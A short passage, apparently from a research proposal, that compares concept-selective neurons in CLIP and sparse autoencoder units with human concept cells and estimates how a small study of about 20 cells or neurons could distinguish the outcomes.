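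| Units of a sparse autoencoder pass, and CLIP's neurons fail | evidence that CLIP represents the concepts, but not in single neurons |

The study could be small and still distinguish some of these outcomes. De Falco and colleagues found a response rate of about 4% for strongly associated subjects. At that rate, 20 human cells tested with five associates each would produce about four responses among 100 pairs. If CLIP's neurons responded to half of their associates, 20 neurons tested the same way would produce about 50.
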